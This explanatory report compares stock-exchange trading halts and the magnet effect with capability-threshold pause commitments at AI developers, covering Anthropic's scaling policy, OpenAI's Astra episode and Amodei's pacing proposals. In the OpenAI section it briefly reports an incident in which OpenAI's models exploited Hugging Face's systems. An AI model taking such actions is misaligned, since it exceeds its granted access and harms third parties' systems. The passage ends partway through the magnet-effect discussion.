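# What evidence on trading halts implies for threshold-triggered pauses in AI development

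## How trading halts work and why exchanges use them

A trading halt is a temporary stop to trading in one security or a whole market. Many stock exchanges impose halts automatically when prices move past a preset level, and economists have argued since the late 1980s about whether such rules calm traders or make them hurry, wait or cheat as prices approach it. Some AI developers and lawmakers have promised or proposed a comparable rule that would stop or slow AI development once a model reaches a preset capability. The question is how much of the evidence from markets applies to such pauses.

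### How a market sets prices

On a modern exchange, buyers and sellers send orders and a computer matches them. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order trades at the best price available. Unmatched orders wait in the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell arranged by price.

Suppose the best offers to buy a share are for 100 shares at $50, 100 at $49 and 100 at $47. A market order to sell 300 shares uses up all three offers, and the last 100 shares sell at $47. That $3 drop is the order's price impact. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly with little price impact. Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell and earn the gap between their two prices, the bid-ask spread. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the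 European Union's securities regulator, describes the spread as payment for two risks. The market maker may be trading with someone better informed, and the price may move before the firm can resell what it has bought. Sudden price jumps increase both risks, so liquidity tends to shrink when sellers most want it.

Volatility is the size of price swings over a period, which analysts often measure as the standard deviation of returns. Guillaumie and colleagues divide it by cause. Fundamental volatility occurs when traders learn something new about a company and push its share price towards a new estimate of its worth. Transitory volatility occurs when people sell out of panic or because they need cash, which temporarily pushes the price away from traders' estimate of the company's worth. Every halt interrupts price discovery, the process by which trading gathers scattered information into a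 price. How much harm this does depends largely on which type of volatility was under way.

### The crash of 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. Over the four trading days ending that Monday, the Dow lost 31%, and US shares lost about $1 trillion in value. President Reagan gave a commission under Nicholas Brady, later Treasury Secretary, 60 days to explain what had happened. Its report is usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

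The Task Force traced the start of the decline to fairly ordinary news about a large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal, which hurt the shares of takeover candidates. In its account, mechanical selling then turned the decline into a crash. Many institutions used a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which a fund limits its losses by selling stock index futures (contracts on the later value of an index) as prices fall. Each fall therefore required more selling. Other institutions anticipated this and tried to sell first. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

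Only 3% of US shares changed hands during the four days, but prices fell enormously because the order book held far too few buyers for so many sellers at once. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" because each portfolio insurer had assumed that it could sell whenever it needed to. That was a reasonable assumption for a single fund, but the funds could not all sell at the same time. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, an essay for a finance centre at MIT, notes that later studies questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed. The case for halts does not depend on the role of that strategy, though, since any large group of sellers with the same motive could produce the same shortage of buyers.

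The Task Force's main conclusion was that shares, futures and options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price) were economically one market, though they traded under separate rules. Arbitrageurs, who buy whichever of the shares and the futures is cheaper and sell the other, normally keep their prices in line. After midday on October 19, the automated order system of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was no longer useful to them, and share and futures prices stopped moving in line, with both markets close to free fall. The Task Force therefore recommended coordinated circuit breakers, which are price limits and trading halts that apply across all the linked markets. It also recommended a single agency for cross-market issues, unified clearing and consistent margin rules. Coordination matters because, as Kodres notes, a halt in one market sends its participants to another.

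US exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts in 1988. Ten years later, a staff report by a federal Working Group gave a reason for them. Trading tends to stop anyway when liquidity runs out in a crash, and a planned halt replaces that improvised, destabilising stop.

### What a halt is supposed to achieve

According to Kodres, the original hope was that a trading halt would calm panic and keep prices from overshooting, and nobody expected it to change the direction of prices. Trading could then resume at a new and possibly lower level.

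Exchanges and economists have since offered several more specific reasons. One is that investors need time to absorb news. Stacey Cunningham, as president of the NYSE, argued that a pause lets them work out what is happening before they decide (quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER*). Another is that it takes time to find buyers, an argument that Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, economists who had worked on the Task Force's staff, developed in theoretical papers. When prices fall fast, potential buyers stay away because they can't tell at what price their orders will go through. A halt that ends in an auction reduces this uncertainty, because buyers can see how many sellers are waiting and can name a price before anything trades.

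Trading halts also give clearing houses time to process trades, check their members' credit and collect extra margin. A clearing house guarantees both sides of every futures contract, and margin is the money traders must pay it each day to cover their losses. In October 1987 no clearing house defaulted, but the fear that one might made some market makers cut back. Kodres considers this extra time one of the better reasons for keeping circuit breakers, even if they fail to reduce volatility.

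There are also serious objections to halts. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, judge the research on circuit breakers to be mixed but slightly unfavourable overall. If prices are falling because of real news, a halt only delays the new price. It also stops people from selling, including some who may need the cash for a margin call, so a rule meant to protect the credit system can strain it. Informed traders may watch the market less closely if they know a halt will alert them. The halt level may also draw prices towards it, a suspected problem known as the magnet effect.

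Much of this disagreement stems from the difference between transitory and fundamental volatility. Guillaumie and colleagues report that circuit breakers work best against transitory volatility and poorly against fundamental volatility. But a trigger based on price alone goes off in both cases, and during a crash it is seldom clear which kind is occurring.

### Four kinds of rule

Sifat and Mohamad use "circuit breaker" for any rule that halts or restricts trading at a preset level, while Guillaumie and colleagues use it only for rules that stop trading. There are four main kinds of circuit breaker in the wider sense.

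A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index moves far enough. In the United States the stop lasts from 15 minutes to the rest of the day.

A single-stock pause does the same for one company's shares. The US version, limit up-limit down, grew out of the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when individual share prices swung wildly within a short time. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the mechanism. No trade may take place more than a set percentage above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5%, 10%, 20% or more, depending on the share. If the price reaches the limit and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

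A price limit sets a ceiling and a floor, and trading may continue at or between them. Futures exchanges used price limits long before 1987 to cap the margin a trader could owe in one day. When Sifat and Mohamad compiled the rules in 2019, shares in Shanghai and Taiwan could move up to 10% in either direction in a day. The United States is now adding a price limit for overnight trading, which major exchanges are due to start on the evening of December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides for bands of generally 20% around recent prices in those sessions, with no automatic pause when a share reaches them.

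A circuit breaker, which stops trading, can limit a fall better than a price limit, which only blocks trades below a floor. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market of 1,000 artificial traders in one share worth 10,000, and set off a fall with a run of mistaken sell orders. Both rules let the price move up to 100 from its level a fixed number of time steps earlier. When that interval was 10,000 steps, the average fall was 315 under either rule. When it was 2,000 steps, the average fall was 1,296 under the price limit and 869 under the circuit breaker. Under the price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up at the floor, and the floor moved down before they expired, so they stayed above the price and kept it from recovering. The simulation covered only errors in a single share, so it is little evidence of how the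 rules would work in a general panic.

The volatility interruption, common in Europe, is a measure between a halt and ordinary trading. If the next trade in a share would fall outside a preset range, the exchange briefly switches from continuous trading to an auction. Traders can still submit orders, but none goes through until the auction sets a single price for all of them. The range may surround a static reference price, such as the previous day's close, to catch slow price changes over the day. It may instead surround a dynamic one, such as the last trade, to catch sudden changes, which often result from a typing error or a faulty program.

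### The US market-wide rule, step by step

Under the 1998 version of the US rule, falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow generally stopped trading for an hour, two hours and the rest of the day respectively (Los Angeles Times, *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*). The present levels took effect in 2013 and use the S&P 500, a broader index, instead of the Dow. They are still in force; MIAX Pearl (2026), a US exchange, kept the market-wide rule "without modification" when it reorganised its rulebook this year.

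Each day's triggers depend on the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000, the next day's three levels would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

- Level 1 is a fall of 7%. Before 3:25 p.m. New York time, it stops trading for 15 minutes.
- Level 2 is a fall of 13%. Before 3:25 p.m., it stops trading for another 15 minutes.
- Level 3 is a fall of 20%. At any time in the trading day, it closes the market until the next day.

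From 3:25 p.m. until the close at 4:00 p.m., only a Level 3 decline halts trading, so a 12% fall at 3:40 p.m. would not. (The SEC excludes 3:25 exactly from the period when Levels 1 and 2 apply, while Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* excludes it in one answer and includes it in another.) Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so if the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and falls 7% again, the next halt comes at 13%. Rises in the index never trigger the rule. Level 1 halts occurred on four days in March 2020.

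When the index reaches a halt level, the securities information processors, which combine prices from all exchanges into one public feed, declare the halt. Each exchange then stops trading in the shares whose main listing is there, and every other exchange must follow. Options trading also stops, futures exchanges have matching limits, and FINRA's *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility* extends the halt to trades that brokers arrange away from any exchange. Traders can still cancel orders and send new ones to a share's main exchange for the reopening.

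The 15-minute halt is a minimum, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Trading in each share resumes through an auction. On Nasdaq, the auction price must be within 5% of the last sale. If it is not, or if market orders on one side remain unmatched, the halt in that share lasts another five minutes and the permitted range widens by 5% in the direction of the buying or selling pressure. On the NYSE, a share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

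### Seven parts of a trigger rule

Any rule of this type has seven parts, and its designers can change one without touching the others.

| Part | What it settles | In the US market-wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The number that sets off the rule | Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close |
| Measurer | Who declares that the number has reached the level | The securities information processors |
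| Level | How far the number must move | 7%, 13% or 20% |
| Who is bound | Which parties must stop | All US stock and options exchanges, and brokers trading elsewhere |
| What stops | Which activities end and which go on | Trades stop; cancellations and orders for the reopening continue |
| Duration | How long the stop lasts | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Release rule | The condition that ends the stop | Elapsed time, then an auction at an acceptable price; after Level 3, the next trading day |

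The 2013 reform changed the quantity, the levels and the duration, but kept the principle that all linked markets stop together. That principle, which the Task Force cared about most, belongs to the fourth part. The overnight bands differ mainly in the fifth part, because they forbid only trades and quotes outside a range.

The seven parts also differ in how much judgement they allow. Whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7% is a matter of arithmetic, since the index is public and its value changes by the second. Reopening allows more judgement. On the NYSE, a designated market maker, a firm with special duties in a given share, may run the auction by hand if conditions call for it, and that can take longer than 15 minutes.

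## AI pause commitments tied to capability thresholds, as of December 2026

Since 2023, several AI developers have published trigger rules that list dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. Sometimes the developer also commits to stop work if the protections are not ready in time. These rules are much looser than a stock exchange's, partly because nobody can observe a model's capabilities as directly as a share price, and developers have revised them often.

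### If-then commitments

People in the field call such a rule an if-then commitment. If a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the work until they are. For example, X might be the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon, and Y might be filters that reliably block such requests, plus strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any filters.

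In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed capabilities that could serve as thresholds. He called them tripwires, meaning abilities dangerous enough to justify strong and costly protections. Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about how soon such abilities would arrive could still agree on what to do if they arrived.

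An if-then commitment leads to a pause only if a model reaches the capability threshold before the developer's safeguards are ready. In contrast, traders can't avoid a Level 1 trading halt by preparing well for it.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, the original policy was based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

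The levels implied a pause. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, Anthropic describes its early commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Keeping that promise requires a company to stop training whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept that commitment but dropped several fixed numbers around it. It had planned a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold, but gave this up because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models, at what it later called a reasonable cost.

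Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is a collective action problem: catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

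Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for the higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

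Critics called the change a broken promise, and the documents support much of this criticism. Anthropic had promised to hold its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and it no longer promises this. In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change openly, before its models reached the levels where it expected to fail to keep the promise. But a conditional promise is valuable mainly because it still holds when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point came closer.

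The episode also shows that an AI threshold is much easier to change than a trading halt level. A US exchange needs the SEC's approval to change its circuit breakers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

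### The threshold in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its most important threshold for a pause concerns automated AI research, and Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

- its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five; or
- there is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research and development.

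For the acceleration case, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

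For this threshold, doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3x in a normal year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, which gives a 9x "effective scaleup". Progress multiplies from year to year, so the threshold would be something like 9 × 9 = 81x in a single year, not 18x. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

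Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July revision addressed whether to compare the rate of progress with the existing trend or with what it would have been without AI tools. These comparisons give different results if AI tools do much of the research while other sources of progress decline. The overall rate could then stay constant, yet be far faster than it would have been without the tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

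### When Anthropic would delay

A model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable". An appendix to the policy describes how Anthropic would then respond to its competitors. Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations.

One condition for a pause is a clear lead, meaning that Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument must establish that outside users, even teams backed by a leading state, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the product or stolen weights. It must also establish that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, would not gain such power, and that the models themselves are unlikely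 to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

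There is a large gap between these situations. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic has no clear lead and the field is not careful, so it has made no commitment to wait. It writes only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases that the appendix does not cover. This gap follows from the collective-action argument, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race. The lead condition may also seldom hold for long, since Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

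Anthropic decides for itself whether all these conditions hold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each Risk Report, a public assessment due every three to six months. The board and the Trust must also approve it if a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and omits too much for the public to judge it. The reviewer can publish disagreements but can't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

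### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stop

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The April 2025 version has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, but training can continue. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

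The pledge soon faced a test. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

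OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores. The largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller ones continued to test the safeguards. OpenAI moved its safety work to the new secure environments first, so that work could resume earliest.

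OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which its models had exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes it hard to say how much of the pause the threshold caused. The episode suggests that a developer may read "halt further development" as stopping each piece of work until it meets a new standard, rather than stopping all development. OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework.

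Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. The framework is organised around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. Since version 3.0, in September 2025, the company's main check has come before release. When a model reaches a relevant level, staff review a safety case, a structured argument that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level, before the company launches the model. For levels that concern AI research, they also do this before large internal deployments. This review is closer to a gate than a halt because it holds back the use of a finished model rather than its training.

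Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to an update to the company's post on version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Proposals from the second half of 2026

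None of these frameworks binds a company's competitors, and in 2026 many employees of the companies began to ask for something that would. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the means to slow down later, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a pause or name a threshold.

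In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His second essay, dated November 30, outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

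Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. During the wait, the developer could still use the new model for other purposes and continue AI research with older models.

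Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier is closer to an if-then commitment with the force of law. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes two options in Amodei's essay: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until they have matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers limits on computing power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He also wants a longer waiting period, because in his group's model 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months.

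According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show at each successive threshold that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. It has left open where the thresholds would be and how a developer would pass.

### Anthropic's own delays

In the same November essay, Amodei described steps Anthropic had already taken, which reporters described differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the company was delaying a training run by at least six weeks. Johnson reported a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN story, also reported a pause in releases.

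*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes three separate delays at Anthropic. He writes that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also restricted the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

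Amodei presents the pretraining delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not a response to an incident. That makes it more like a discretionary halt called by an exchange's managers than a circuit breaker. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had criticised an earlier round of such slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

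Pauses are hard to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may eventually be able to, because Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's.

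Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this almost worthless. He assumes six more generations of models before humans can no longer stop the process, which makes the total gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the full 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do so too. Lifland sees some value in the trial as a way to practise the technique.

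### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make safety frameworks compulsory. Anthropic says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. None of the three sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model. The EU's code comes closest, because a developer that signs it agrees to proceed only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. However, signing is voluntary, and the developer defines what is acceptable.

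Amodei's proposals imply that US officials lack the power to order such a pause. He wants new legislation to let the government block both commercial releases and internal training or deployment when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Every pause that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 was voluntary.

### A market halt beside an AI pause

The table uses the seven parts of a trigger rule to compare the US market-wide halt with Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead and with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

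| Part | US market-wide halt | Anthropic with a clear lead | OpenAI at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Models' ability to do Anthropic's research, or the pace of AI progress | Ability to attack well-defended systems without human help |
| Measurer | The securities information processors | Anthropic | OpenAI, with some outside testers |
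| Level | 7%, 13% or 20% | Full substitution for research staff, or a doubled rate of progress | New exploits across many hardened systems, or a new attack from start to finish |
| Who is bound | All US stock and options exchanges, and brokers trading elsewhere | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What stops | Trades | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Further development; in August 2026, work below the new security standard |
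| Duration | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Open | Open |
| Release rule | Elapsed time, then an auction; after Level 3, the next trading day | A strong argument that risk is contained, or the loss of the lead | Safeguards and security standards fit for the Critical level |

Of the AI rules, the proposed waiting period is the most like a trading halt because it has a fixed minimum length. But someone would still have to judge whether a new model was "significantly" more capable than earlier ones.

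Trading halts and AI pauses also differ greatly in who must stop. The US halt covers all the linked markets, as the Brady commission wanted, while Anthropic and OpenAI can bind only themselves. Under Anthropic's release rule, a delay can end when a competitor catches up, even if the danger that caused the delay remains.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. The S&P 500 is a public number that moves continuously, but a developer has to infer capability from tests, and the results can be unclear for a long time. OpenAI took 25 days to move from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to concluding that Astra met it. Anthropic had a similar problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, and the results were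 still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

The companies bound by these thresholds also run many of the tests, though outside groups take part in some. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, government institutes and private firms evaluated the biological and cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's published safety documentation listed no outside evaluator for the model's ability to improve AI. Anthropic's threshold and the proposed waiting period both depend on that ability.

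OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. The company has published how its own scores changed over time. Perplexity would be more like a price because a developer can compute it throughout training, which would give a nearly continuous reading. But predicting text well is not itself dangerous, so someone would still have to work out which score corresponds to which dangerous ability.

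Traders always know how far the market is from a halt. An AI developer estimates its distance from a threshold when it runs tests, and competitors and the public usually learn the result only when the developer publishes it.

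## Why a known halt level might pull prices towards it

Traders always know how far the market is from a halt, so they can act before it happens. Economists worry that this makes halts more likely. A trader who expects the market to close may sell at once, and if enough traders do so, their sales push prices down to the level that triggers the halt. This is called the magnet effect. In the older of its two main models, the early sellers are people who need to sell that day, while in the newer one they are investors who have borrowed money to buy shares.

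### What counts as a magnet effect

A price can fall to a halt level for reasons unrelated to the halt rule. It may have momentum, because bad news is still spreading or some traders are selling whatever has been falling. It may also reach the level by chance.

Chance alone can look a lot like a magnet. Suppose a price moves at random, with no trend and a volatility of σ per day. The probability that it touches a level d below it within h days is roughly

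2 × [1 − Φ(d / (σ√h))],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Let volatility be 3% a day and h be 30 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The probability is then about 2% when the price is 2% above the level, 23% when it is 1% above, and 55% when it is 0.5% above. The price becomes much more likely to reach the level as it gets closer, though nobody in this example has reacted to the halt rule at all.

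A magnet effect is therefore a difference between a market with the rule and one without it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) compares the probability that the price will reach the halt level within 10 or 30 minutes in each market. In its model, the rule makes almost no difference when the price is far from the level. The gap widens as the price approaches the level, then closes at the very end because both probabilities reach 100%. *Circuit Breakers and Contagion* (Liu and Zeng, 2018) adds a second criterion, that the index falls faster as it nears the level.

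Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, distinguish three forms the pull can take: the price may become more likely to keep falling, swing more widely, or make sudden jumps more often. A study that measured only the trend could miss a magnet effect that worked through jumps.

### Traders who need to sell today

The theory goes back to *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). Its model has two trading periods and focuses on traders who know nothing special about the shares but need to trade anyway, such as a fund that must raise cash because its clients are withdrawing money.

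Without a circuit breaker, these traders split their orders between the two periods to reduce their price impact. Suppose every 100 shares in an order lower the price it gets by $1, and the price recovers between periods. Selling 200 shares at once costs $2 a share, or $400 in total. Selling 100 in each period costs $1 a share, or $200 in total.

A circuit breaker makes splitting an order across two periods risky. If the price reaches the limit in the first period, the market closes and the second half of the order does not sell. When the price is near the limit, traders therefore sell more in the first period and accept a worse price to be sure of selling. Chen and colleagues point out that the first period also has less liquidity to absorb these orders. The price moves further than it otherwise would, which makes it more likely to reach the limit.

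Traders in this model neither panic nor make mistakes. Subrahmanyam describes their early trades as suboptimal because they would have spread them out if they had been sure the market would stay open. The argument also applies to buyers when a price is rising towards an upper limit.

### When selling early pays

These decisions can reinforce one another. Suppose the index is down 6%, and the market shuts for the day if the fall reaches 7%. A trader who must sell today will lose 3% if the market shuts first, perhaps by having to borrow at a penalty rate. Selling everything now instead of spreading the sales over the afternoon costs an extra 0.5%.

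If p is the probability of a halt, waiting has an expected cost of p × 3%. Selling early is cheaper when

p × 3% > 0.5%, or p > 1/6.

At a 10% chance of a halt, waiting costs 0.3% on average, so the trader should wait. At 20%, it costs 0.6%, so the trader should sell.

Now suppose that 100 traders are in this position, and that each early sale raises the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points. If they all wait, the chance stays at 10% and each is right to wait. If they all sell, it rises to 20% and each is right to sell. Either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what the traders expect of each other. A trader who expects at least 67 of the others to sell should sell too.

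The rush leaves everyone worse off, because each trader pays 0.5% instead of an expected 0.3% and the halt becomes twice as likely. But no trader can fix this alone, since one trader waiting lowers the chance of a halt by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Changing these numbers can remove the reason to rush. If the crowd of sellers raised the extra cost of selling early from 0.5% to 0.7%, the break-even chance would be 23%, and a 20% chance would no longer justify selling early. If being locked in cost only 1%, the break-even chance would be 50%. Theory alone therefore can't establish that a given halt rule has a magnet effect, because the effect depends on how much traders stand to lose by waiting, how much they pay to sell early, and how strongly their sales move the index.

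### Investors who disagree and borrow

Subrahmanyam's model takes traders' need to sell as given. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the halt itself makes traders want to sell. The paper's 2017 draft explains the mechanism with numbers.

Two groups of investors trade a single stock, which stands for the whole market and pays out once, at the end of the day. Both groups see the expected payout change from moment to moment, but they disagree about how fast it will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy more stock than their own wealth would cover, which is called leverage. The pessimists lend to them and sell stock short, which means selling borrowed shares.

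While the market is open, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. In the draft's main example, the optimists own 90% of the wealth and the pessimists value the stock 2% lower at the start of the day. Without a halt rule, the price therefore starts only about 0.2% below the optimists' valuation.

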